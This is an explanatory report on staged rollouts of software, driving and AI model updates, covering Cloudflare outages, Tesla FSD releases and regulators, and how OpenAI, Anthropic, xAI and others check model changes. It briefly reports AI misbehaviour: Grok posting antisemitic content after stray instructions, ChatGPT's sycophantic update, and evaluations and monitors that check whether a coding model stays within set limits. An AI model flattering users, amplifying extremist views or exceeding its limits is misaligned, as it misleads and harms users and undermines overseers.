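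On 5 December, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. As part of this work, engineers began a staged rollout of a larger memory buffer for checking requests. They noticed during the rollout that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off through the instant configuration system. This triggered a years-old bug, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

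The December fault affected only customers who were on the older software and used a particular set of security rules, and nearly every request to their websites failed. A random 1% of customers would have included many of them, but a first group drawn only from customers on the newer software would have included none. Engineers can guard against this by deliberately choosing some members of the group so that it contains every software version and every common combination of settings.

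Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to stage configuration changes in the same way as software. In February 2026, a change made under this plan caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task that was meant to remove only the customer address ranges waiting for deletion but, because of a bug, started to remove all of them. The task worked through the list gradually, so only a quarter of the ranges had gone offline when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. No automatic check ran between removals, so stopping the task depended on someone noticing the problem.

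Cloudflare had completed the plan by May 2026. A tool called Snapstone now releases most configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. On Workers, the company's service for running customers' programs, free customers receive changes first. This protects paying customers, but the two groups probably use different features, so a fault in a paid feature may appear only in a later step.

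### A chatbot with the wrong instructions

Changing the text that reaches a language model can cause the same kind of failure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X, sometimes without provocation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software upstream of the model without changing the model itself, and the update accidentally added outdated instructions to the text Grok received.

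xAI experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible. It blamed three of them, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. As a result, Grok repeated and reinforced extremist views that it found in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies on X.

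xAI said that it tests each new model before connecting it to Grok, and that staff monitor the bot's behaviour. It described no canary group, rollout steps or rollback trigger for this update, so the change probably reached all users at once.

A canary group would have reduced the number of harmful posts, but it might not have revealed the fault quickly. The instructions made Grok follow the tone of a thread, so friendly threads would mostly have produced harmless answers. The update also went live late at night in California, and xAI said it disabled the bot the next afternoon because of increasing abuse. Overnight, a small group of users might have had very few of the conversations that produced the worst answers.

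The cause is also less certain than xAI's account suggests. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. With two changes in a few days and no control group, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

xAI had already had trouble with unchecked prompt changes. In February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, an employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, and Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, according to CNBC Africa, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the system prompt without a review and to set up round-the-clock monitoring. But a review of the prompt does not necessarily cover other software that adds text to it,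 and such software caused the July incident by xAI's account.

### Why urgent fixes skip steps

Companies often have good reasons to hurry. Once a security flaw is public, attackers can exploit it on every machine that lacks the fix. Releasing it to a small group first limits the harm if the fix is faulty, but leaves everyone else exposed to attack. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare built their instant systems for this kind of emergency. A reliability engineer notes in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) that Cloudflare was trying to improve things when it made them worse.

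The pressure increased in 2026 because AI tools made flaws much easier to find. In November, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at another security company, told Reuters in the same article that emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

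That month, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) cautiously links them to the race to fix flaws before attackers use them. There is still little evidence that hurried patching was the main cause. The US government found no sign that the outages were connected, and Microsoft traced its own partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. That rollout lasted for months, so it was hardly rushed. Microsoft's outage looks more like the earlier cases in which a fault had no effect until something triggered it, in this instance a server upgrade.

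Even in an emergency, a company usually has time for a very small, short first step. If it sends a fix to 1% of its machines and waits ten minutes, the other 99% are exposed for only ten minutes longer. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, automated monitoring detected the problem about three minutes after the first errors, so a ten-minute first step would probably have let Cloudflare stop either change early. It would not reliably catch faults with a delayed or rare trigger, such as the one at Google Cloud.

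Most fixes are also less urgent than they seem. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. Nobody can be sure in advance which ones attackers will choose, but with so few exploited, the fast path should probably be an exception. Cloudflare similarly concluded that near-instant changes to its own network are rarely necessary.

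Changes to system prompts and other text that reaches a model need the same treatment as code changes, with a canary group, a bake time and an easy rollback. A company that discovers dangerous answers may have to change a prompt within minutes, but even a short canary stage can at least show whether the new prompt makes the model refuse everything or produce nonsense.

Companies disagree about whether anyone should be able to skip the stages. Since its October outages, Microsoft has required even manual clean-ups on Azure Front Door to go through the stages. Cloudflare keeps emergency procedures that give selected staff extra powers during an incident, and more than 200 employees practised them in April 2026. Such powers are easier to justify when a network is already down than during routine maintenance, which is when Microsoft's bypass happened.

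### Employees and volunteers as first groups

Many companies release an update to their own employees first, then to volunteers. These groups are observant and easy to reach, and they have agreed to try unfinished software. An employee who sees a strange answer can send it straight to the team responsible, with a good description of what happened, while most customers would just try again or leave.

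The same qualities make them unlike the public. Employees know how the product should work and may unconsciously avoid its weak points. They tend to have newer devices, better connections and similar jobs. Volunteers are often enthusiasts who use a product heavily and forgive its faults. The same may be true of Tesla owners who choose early access to its driving software. Employees sometimes use a different version of the product from customers, as when some of Anthropic's staff used builds of Claude Code other than the public one.

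A larger group of this kind does not solve the problem. Suppose a model update makes answers in Hindi much worse, and 5% of the public but only 0.1% of employees write in Hindi. Among 1,000 employees, about one would probably encounter the fault, compared with about 50 people in a random group of the same size. If no employees write in Hindi, the company would not detect the fault even with 10,000 of them in the group.

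Comparing volunteers with everyone else is also unreliable. If volunteers have fewer problems than the control group, the new version may be better, or the volunteers may be more skilled. A company can avoid this by giving the new version to a random half of the volunteers and keeping the other half on the old one. The result then applies only to volunteers, but the company can adjust it for everyone else by giving more weight to the kinds of users who are scarce among them. Weighting can't make up for kinds of users who are missing entirely, so the next step still needs a small random sample of the public.

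## How Tesla releases driving software: employees, early-access owners, then the fleet

Tesla sends new versions of its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to its cars over the internet. A major version usually goes to employees first, then to owners in an early-access programme and finally to everyone else with a suitable car. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary roads, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The employees and volunteers who try a version first can therefore stop many of its mistakes before anyone gets hurt, which most software testers can't do.

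### The release order since 2020

Tesla sent the first test version, or beta, to a small group of selected owners on 20 October 2020. A year later it let other owners apply and chose among them by Safety Score, a number from 0 to 100 based on how they drove. The score fell for hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely, collision warnings and ignoring the car's reminders to pay attention. The first applicants to receive the beta, in October 2021, had perfect scores. Tesla gradually accepted lower ones, and in November 2022 it dropped the score requirement for owners in North America who had paid for the software.

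Tesla released version 12 of its driving software to employees first, in November 2023, and to customers from early 2024. This version replaced most of the hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on videos of human driving, so it could fail in situations that earlier versions had handled well. Version 14 reached its first customers in October 2025, and version 14 Lite, for cars with an older computer, went to early-access owners in June 2026.

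Version 15, the newest release, follows the same order. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first customers received it on 21 November 2026. These are early-access members whose cars have the newer HW4 computer. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has announced a wide release for December.

Recall filings and the documents of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, give an idea of how many cars are now involved:

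| Date | Cars counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Cars running version 10.3 of the beta | 11,704 |
| January 2022 | Cars with any version of the beta | 53,822 |
| February 2023 | Cars with any version of the beta | 362,758 |
| October 2025 | Cars equipped with FSD (estimate) | 2,882,566 |
| March 2026 | Cars equipped with FSD (estimate) | 3.2 million |

The last two figures include cars whose owners rarely or never use FSD, so the growth in actual use is smaller than it looks.

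Between early access and the full release, Tesla releases the software to more owners in waves. Outsiders track these waves through websites such as TeslaFi, which record the software version on their subscribers' cars. Their estimates probably overstate how much of the fleet has a new version, because people who pay to log their car's data tend to be keen on new software.

### What Tesla does not publish

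Tesla publishes release notes for each version, but it does not publish the criteria for moving a version to the next group, the limits at which it would stop a rollout, or how often drivers take over from each version of the software. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the wide release depends on results. Musk announced the December date for version 15 when its first customers had barely begun to use it, though Tesla may still postpone the release if the results are poor.

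Tesla said that a new vision encoder, the part of the software that interprets camera images, had improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. This is the only number Tesla gave, and it is hard to interpret because, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Tesla gave neither the starting figure nor the driving conditions. The news site Electrek, which Faisal quotes, estimates that version 15 would need a critical intervention about every 50,000 miles, which implies one about every 2,000 miles before.

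Even with a baseline, the ratio would mean little unless similar drivers had used each version on similar roads. Tesla has not said whether it compares versions by randomly assigning them to early-access owners.

In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla how it decides that a feature is mature enough to lose the "beta" label, and how it justifies releasing beta features on public roads. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for any comparisons between versions and for Tesla's definition of "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents as a measure of performance. In ordinary software, a regression is something that worked in the old version and works less well in the new one, so Tesla evidently makes some comparison of this kind.

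Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for several of them, including part of the answer on regressions. The public may never see the details. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response in the same investigation, so no public version exists.

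### Version 10.3: a fault that owners noticed overnight

Version 10.3 is the best-documented case in which Tesla's method worked. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the form that a US carmaker files for a recall, gives the sequence:

1. **Late on Saturday 23 October 2021**, Tesla released the version to early-access owners.
2. **On Sunday morning**, owners began to report false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others it turned off the two functions, returned to an earlier version, or did both.
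3. **By Sunday evening**, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had found the cause.
4. **On Monday morning**, after testing overnight, Tesla began to send out a corrected version and turned the functions back on.
5. **On Tuesday**, it decided to declare a recall.

By Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the correction or a later version. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The fault could occur on a drive after the car had been parked in Sentry Mode, which monitors the car's surroundings for intruders, or had been waiting for a command to drive itself to its owner. In both states, one of the computer's two chips sleeps to save power. When the car woke up, communication between the chips could fail. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles, which could set off the warnings and the brakes.

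A test drive that began with the car fully awake would not have revealed this. But thousands of owners had parked overnight, many of them presumably with Sentry Mode on. The first group was useful because it included cars in an ordinary state that the tests had apparently not covered.

The other conditions were mostly met. The signal was unmistakable because a chime and a message accompanied the false braking, and it came within hours, while only early-access owners had the version. The rollback worked less well, because cars on which Tesla had turned off emergency braking lacked that safety feature until they received the corrected version, which Tesla began sending out the next day. Tesla presumably judged this safer than unexpected braking, which can cause a rear-end collision.

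Tesla describes only a single release to the early-access group. A smaller first step would probably have worked just as well. If one car in 50 had shown the fault that morning, a release to 500 cars would have produced about ten cases, enough for Tesla to notice before updating the other 11,000 cars.

### Rolling stops: a function that worked as designed

The first beta, from October 2020, let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. It remained in use for 15 months.

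According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the function worked only at all-way stops, where drivers from every direction must stop. The owner had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. It also required good visibility, a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the intersection, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. If any of these conditions was not met, the car made a full stop.

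By January 2022 the recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no warranty claims, field reports, crashes or injuries connected with the "rolling stop" function. It met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January to discuss the function and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. A software version due in early February disabled it. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, Tesla wrote that it had issued the recall "proactively", but the dates suggest that the regulator strongly influenced the decision.

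The cars were doing what Tesla's engineers intended, so the usual improvements to a staged release, such as a smaller first group, a longer bake time or a better statistical test, would not have revealed a problem. A comparison with a control group might even have favoured the new version, since its cars passed through quiet intersections a little sooner. Few owners had reason to complain, because the function saved them time.

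Tesla also had the data to count every rolling stop, because the software had to recognise the intersection and measure the car's speed before making one. But a count would have alerted Tesla to a problem only if someone had already decided that rolling stops were a fault, since the car's sensors don't measure whether a manoeuvre is legal.

The function could still have been dangerous, even though many people drive this way, its conditions were cautious, and there were no known crashes. Those conditions relied on the car's ability to detect pedestrians and cyclists. A full stop gives everyone more time if the cameras miss a person, and the function removed that time when the software wrongly classified the intersection as empty. Such errors may be rare enough that 15 months of driving, most of it in far fewer than 53,822 cars, would not produce a collision.

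### Traffic violations are still hard to count

NHTSA has been investigating similar behaviour since October 2025. The reports involve cars that ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane while FSD was on. When the investigation began, the agency knew of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action on that intersection.

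When NHTSA asked Tesla how many such reports it had, staff had to read through keyword search results one by one because the searches returned many unrelated records. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), 8,313 records remained in January 2026 and Tesla could process about 300 a day, which meant more than five weeks of work.

These records were complaints and incident reports, but Tesla may also count violations automatically in its driving data. If it doesn't, it can't use traffic violations as a rollback trigger, because a version could reach the whole fleet before staff finished reading the reports about it. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to provide its own tests and a list of relevant software changes.

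Drivers' complaints show what drivers can feel more reliably than what is dangerous. Sudden braking alarms everyone in the car, but a driver may not notice that the car is going slightly too fast past a school. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the four-year-old inquiry in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low.

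US regulators are looking into whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted speed limits in school zones, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Tesla says that version 15 chooses more suitable speeds there, but it has not said whether the change is a response to the inquiry.

### What a supervising driver adds

A driver who takes over can prevent harm and also creates a record of where the software went wrong. Users of a web service can report a failed request, but they usually can't step in and complete it correctly.

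Interventions are also far more common than crashes, so Tesla can detect a bad version much sooner by counting them. Suppose 10,000 early-access cars each drive 30 miles a day on a new version, 300,000 miles in total. Tesla would see about six critical interventions a day if the rate were one every 50,000 miles, and about 150 if it were one every 2,000 miles. One day would be enough to tell these rates apart. US roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, a distance this group would need almost nine months to drive.

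Engineers have to decide which interventions matter, because drivers also take over when they prefer another lane, want to let someone in or become nervous without good reason. Engineers can simulate the seconds after a takeover to estimate whether there would have been a crash without it, but the estimate depends on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave. Tesla has not publicly explained exactly what makes an intervention "critical".

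### How supervision distorts the results

Crash statistics do not include crashes that the driver prevents. The number of crashes with FSD on therefore reflects both the software and the driver, and a dangerous version may have a good record if its first drivers are very attentive. Tesla's original selection of drivers made this more likely, because Safety Score favoured careful ones.

As a simplified example, suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 2,000 miles. Drivers who catch 99% of these mistakes leave one uncorrected every 200,000 miles, while drivers who catch 90% leave one every 20,000 miles. When Tesla moves the same version from the careful drivers to the others, uncorrected mistakes per mile increase tenfold, but interventions fall by about 9% because less attentive drivers take over less often. An engineer who watched only interventions would think the version had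 become slightly safer.

Better software can have the same effect if drivers come to trust it too much. Suppose a new version makes 25 times fewer mistakes, or one every 50,000 miles. If drivers now miss 25% of them instead of 1%, there is still one uncorrected mistake every 200,000 miles, the same rate as before. Attention may not realistically fall that far, but it is not obvious how attentive people can remain when they have to step in only once every few years.

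Tesla's publicity may make the problem worse. In its July letter, NHTSA listed 15 statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether they exaggerate what the system can do. When a user asked whether he could text while using a recent version, Musk answered yes, depending on the surrounding traffic. Another post featured a driver making espresso. If drivers follow such suggestions, their interventions become a less reliable measure of a new version when it most needs monitoring.

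A driver also needs time and a reason to intervene. In some of the traffic-violation reports, the car moved into an oncoming lane with little warning. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), part of a separate investigation, covers nine crashes in glare, fog and dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its cameras had a poor view or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. A driver who thinks the cameras have a clear view has no particular reason to take over.

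That investigation also raises doubts about how quickly Tesla learns of harm. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an improved detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

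### Other road users did not agree to take part

Early-access owners choose to try unfinished software, but cyclists and others sharing the road with them do not, and they usually can't tell which version a car is running. A smaller first group exposes fewer bystanders, but it also means that people who live near early-access owners face the first days of every new version.

In 2021, NHTSA wrote that FSD "is capable of and is being used on public roads" despite the beta label. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the agency was also concerned about limits on what participating drivers could disclose about safety problems. Such limits would make outsiders more dependent on Tesla for information about a test that affects them.

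Tesla replies that FSD requires a fully attentive driver, who remains responsible for the car, so a new version should be no more dangerous to others than an ordinary driver. It also says that driving with FSD is safer than driving without it. If that is true, bystanders benefit on average even though nobody asked them, and delaying a better version would leave them at greater risk.

The argument about attentive drivers holds only if drivers pay attention, which the espresso video does little to encourage. The safety argument depends on Tesla's statistics. In a June 2026 letter to the regulator, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators called the analysis behind those statistics weak and misleading. Even sound statistics would not show whether a particular release is acceptable, because fleet figures describe versions that have already been tested over millions of miles. In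 the first week of a new version, a bystander needs to know whether it is at least as safe as the version it replaces, and Tesla does not publish that comparison.

### Rules for driving updates

US carmakers do not need approval before releasing new driving software. NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a safety defect. In January 2023, it asked Tesla to recall the FSD beta because cars could go straight ahead from turn-only lanes, roll through stop signs, enter intersections on a yellow light without due caution, or respond too slowly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed in February to recall 362,758 cars, and corrected the software over the internet.

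Investigators are again examining some of the same behaviour, including driving straight ahead from turn-only lanes. It isn't clear whether the correction failed or a later version brought the fault back. The latter is plausible because version 12 replaced much of the code that Tesla had corrected. A company that fixes a fault like this should therefore check for it in every later release.

The American process is also slower than Tesla's software releases. NHTSA began its visibility investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this analysis as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. Tesla has released versions 14 and 15 since the investigation began, so by the time the agency decides, many of the cars will be running software that did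 not exist when the crashes happened.

In Europe, UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a certified process for managing software updates. If an update affects something the authorities have approved, the carmaker must check with them again before releasing it.

China went further in April 2025. A few weeks after a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance crashed and killed three people, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using customers for public beta tests of such systems. Carmakers must test an update thoroughly and obtain approval before sending it to customers' cars. They can apparently still release an approved update gradually, but they can't run an early-access programme like Tesla's, in which owners try unfinished software on public roads. The ban gives bystanders some protection, but carmakers lose the kind of evidence that exposed the fault in version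 10.3 overnight, unless their own test drivers use the cars in as many ordinary ways as thousands of owners do.

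## How AI companies release model updates

AI companies describe how they check model updates in more detail than Tesla does, but they rarely publish the figures outsiders would need to judge a rollout, such as the size of the first group or the length of each step.

### OpenAI's checks in May 2025

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a few days after it began to withdraw an update that had made the chatbot too eager to please. At the time, its engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one new model. That model went through four kinds of check:

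1. **Offline evaluations.** These fixed tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
2. **Hands-on checks.** Experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to the model and judged whether its behaviour felt right. OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks".
3. **Safety evaluations.** Most of these tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help. Others covered sensitive questions, for example about suicide. The most advanced models also went through tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
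4. **An A/B test.** A small number of users received the new model. OpenAI looked at their thumbs up and thumbs down, which of two answers they preferred when shown both, and how they used ChatGPT.

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those results mainly to track progress. Staff considered everything else when deciding whether to launch, and they launched the April update even though some of the expert testers had doubts about it.

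The A/B test came last and served partly as a canary release, because a badly broken model would presumably have received many thumbs down. But the test mostly measured what users liked, and none of its listed metrics directly measured whether answers were harmful.

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model before launch and give direct feedback.

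### What OpenAI had changed by late 2026

There is little public evidence of the alpha phase. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention one between May 2025 and August 2026. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* describes a list of "alpha" models that briefly appeared in ChatGPT, apparently by accident. OpenAI was evidently testing something it called "alpha", but the list does not show whether users could volunteer or whether their feedback affected a launch.

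There is better evidence that OpenAI monitors the content of answers after a release. In June 2025, it rolled back a new version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more "content flags". OpenAI did not mention any crashes or failed requests. It also did not explain what raises a flag, or whether the monitoring triggered the rollback automatically or only alerted staff.

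OpenAI has also added a test, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that uses real conversations without exposing any users to the new model. Researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write its own. Graders then count the faults. This resembles traffic teeing with past conversations and, like teeing, cannot show how the user would have replied to the new answer.

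The researchers checked their predictions against what happened after release. The typical (median) prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been predicted as 15, though some errors were much larger. The method cannot measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce about 500 faults in 100 million messages. OpenAI says the results have already influenced its deployment decisions.

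In August 2026, OpenAI launched a model update despite conflicting test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the new default models with the version from June. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model, fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop that made unacceptable messages three times as common. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in its online experiments. It said that it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the results differed.

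This is better evidence than thumbs-up ratings, because the online experiments now measured harmful answers directly. The new model also did better on the self-harm test than the version from May, which had scored 85.2%. But conversations as difficult as those in the test are probably rare in ordinary use, so a small experiment could miss even a threefold increase in harmful answers. OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations the experiment included, which makes its decision hard to judge.

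OpenAI also changes default settings based on experiments. In January 2026 it shortened one model's thinking time at two settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the time at a third setting, for people who want more thorough reasoning, and did not restore it until 4 February, 25 days later.

### Employees and paying customers first

OpenAI now gives even its own employees access to its most capable models in stages. A model that works inside the company's systems could do serious damage there before any customer sees it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model first had to pass alignment evaluations, which test, among other things, whether it stays within the limits people have set for it. It then went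 through a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding agent. An automated monitor alerted staff who could stop its work.

Companies often release new models to higher-paying customers first. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6.1 Sol went to subscribers of the expensive Pro plan before other paying customers. In October 2026, GPT-6 reached paying customers one day before free users. The notes do not give percentages or explain what would stop a rollout.

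This October rollout was a limited test because most paying customers received a model called GPT-6 Sol, while free users received GPT-6 Luna. On the first day, OpenAI could find faults in the features that both groups shared, such as the new interactive displays, but could learn little about Luna's answers. OpenAI's order, the reverse of Cloudflare's on Workers, gives paying customers new features sooner but exposes them to new faults first.

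### Anthropic's commitments of April 2026

After three changes made Claude Code worse, Anthropic announced new rules for its releases. Any change that might make the model less intelligent in exchange for another benefit, such as speed, would go through a soak period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.

Anthropic would also run a wide range of tests on changes to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. Engineers would continue to remove individual lines from the prompt to measure what each one does. Instructions intended for one model would reach only that model. The company also wanted more of its staff to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, which would make employees a more representative first group.

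These commitments address weaknesses, but Anthropic did not say how long a soak period lasts, how many users are in the first step or what result would trigger a rollback. The promise of a gradual rollout also depends on someone recognising in advance that a change might reduce intelligence. One of the three faults was a bug in a change that engineers had intended as a simple efficiency improvement, so a similar change might not be released gradually.

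### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google's guide to its Gemini models explains how developers can choose between versions but does not describe a percentage rollout. Google releases experimental models to gather feedback and warns that they are usually unsuitable for production. Developers may use preview models in production, but Google can withdraw them with two weeks' notice.

Microsoft sells access to models from several companies through its Foundry service. It upgrades many customers region by region, according to a summary of one of Microsoft's guides (news.baeke.info, 2026). Anyone monitoring for faults could therefore notice a problem in one region before the upgrade reaches the next.

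Microsoft also offers a router that chooses a model for each request. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models to the router and removed four older models. Customers with the default settings received this change automatically, so different models could begin answering the same requests without any change to the customers' own software. The change did not apply automatically to customers who had chosen their own list of models.

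In May 2025, xAI promised to review prompt changes. Such reviews can't replace releasing a change to a small group of users first, because a reviewer sees the prompt but not the conversations it will affect.

### How this compares with web services

| | Web services | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Anthropic, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Amazon: the smallest possible unit, such as one virtual machine | "A small number" of users; no figure given | No figure given |
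| Bake time | Amazon: at least 1 hour, then at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions | No figure given | A soak period for some changes; no length given |
| Metrics | Crashes, failed requests, response times | Ratings, preferences and usage; by August 2026 also undesirable answers | Evaluations on each model |
| Automatic trigger | Yes, with limits set in advance | Automated monitoring; no limits given | None described |
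| Who decides | Software, with engineers stepping in after an alert | Staff, after weighing the results | Not stated |

OpenAI and Anthropic may have internal rules even though the figures are missing. Web companies also have an easier task, since they can set a limit on failed requests without arguing about what counts as a failure. But companies can publish the size of the first group and the bake time as easily for a chatbot as for a website.

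### Restricting a model is different from staging an update

Companies also call a release phased when they limit who may use a new model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that those businesses could fix security weaknesses, much as Anthropic had restricted its model Mythos. In such cases, companies limit access because the model works well and the wrong people might use it.

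A staged update normally ends with everyone on the same version, but a restriction on who can use a model may last indefinitely. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research that only approved organisations may use. Approved users are a poor canary group for the public because the company has selected them for being unusually trustworthy. A company can still stage an update to a restricted model by sending it to a few approved users first.

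Governments may also get access to a model before any customers do. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch* describes a voluntary US framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default because it keeps useful tools from the public, including people who defend computer systems.

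### Fixed versions and moving names

Companies that build products on a model usually access it through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Each request names a model. Some names always refer to the same version, and a customer who uses one has "pinned" that version. Other names are aliases, which the provider occasionally points to a newer version.

The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to a fixed version from September 2025, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest version of that model. Anthropic typically pointed such aliases to a new version within a week of its release and advised customers to use fixed versions in finished products. However, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that, from the 4.6 generation onwards, names without a date also refer to a single fixed version.

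Other companies have similar aliases. Google points gemini-flash-latest to each new release and promises two weeks' notice only if the change could break customers' software. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model used in ChatGPT, and the company changed that model four times between late June and late November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products.

A customer who uses an alias receives an update when the provider decides. Pinning a version postpones the update and lets the customer test it first, but it keeps only part of the system constant. Anthropic doesn't change the weights behind a name, but it may change the request routing, the safety classifiers or the software that selects each word, and any of these changes can slightly alter the answers. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images. It didn't change the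 models' names, but it advised customers to repeat their tests. Customers therefore need to test pinned versions regularly too.

### How a customer runs its own canary

Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, recommends an offline test followed by a small amount of real traffic. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read 1,000 letters a day and extract the amount that each customer is claiming. It could test a new version as follows:

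1. It keeps the old version running and sets up the new one beside it, so that staff can switch between them by changing a setting.
2. Both versions read the same collection of past letters, including unusual and sensitive ones. The insurer has decided in advance which results count as a pass.
3. If the new version passes, it receives 5% of each day's letters.
4. The insurer compares the accuracy of the amounts, the format of the output, the response time and the cost.
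5. It then gives the new version more letters or switches back.

The insurer can compare each extracted amount with the one a clerk later confirms, so software can count the wrong answers. The company that made the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would see only a normal-looking number. These checks are necessary because, as news.baeke.info notes, a new model may leave out fields or write longer, more cautious summaries while error rates stay the same.

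Small differences take time to detect. If the old version gets 95% of the amounts right and the new one 93%, the insurer needs about 1,300 answers from the new version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard significance test at the 5% level. At 50 letters a day, collecting them takes almost four weeks. The offline test is much faster because both versions can process thousands of old letters in a day, but it covers only the kinds of letters the insurer has already received and chosen to include.

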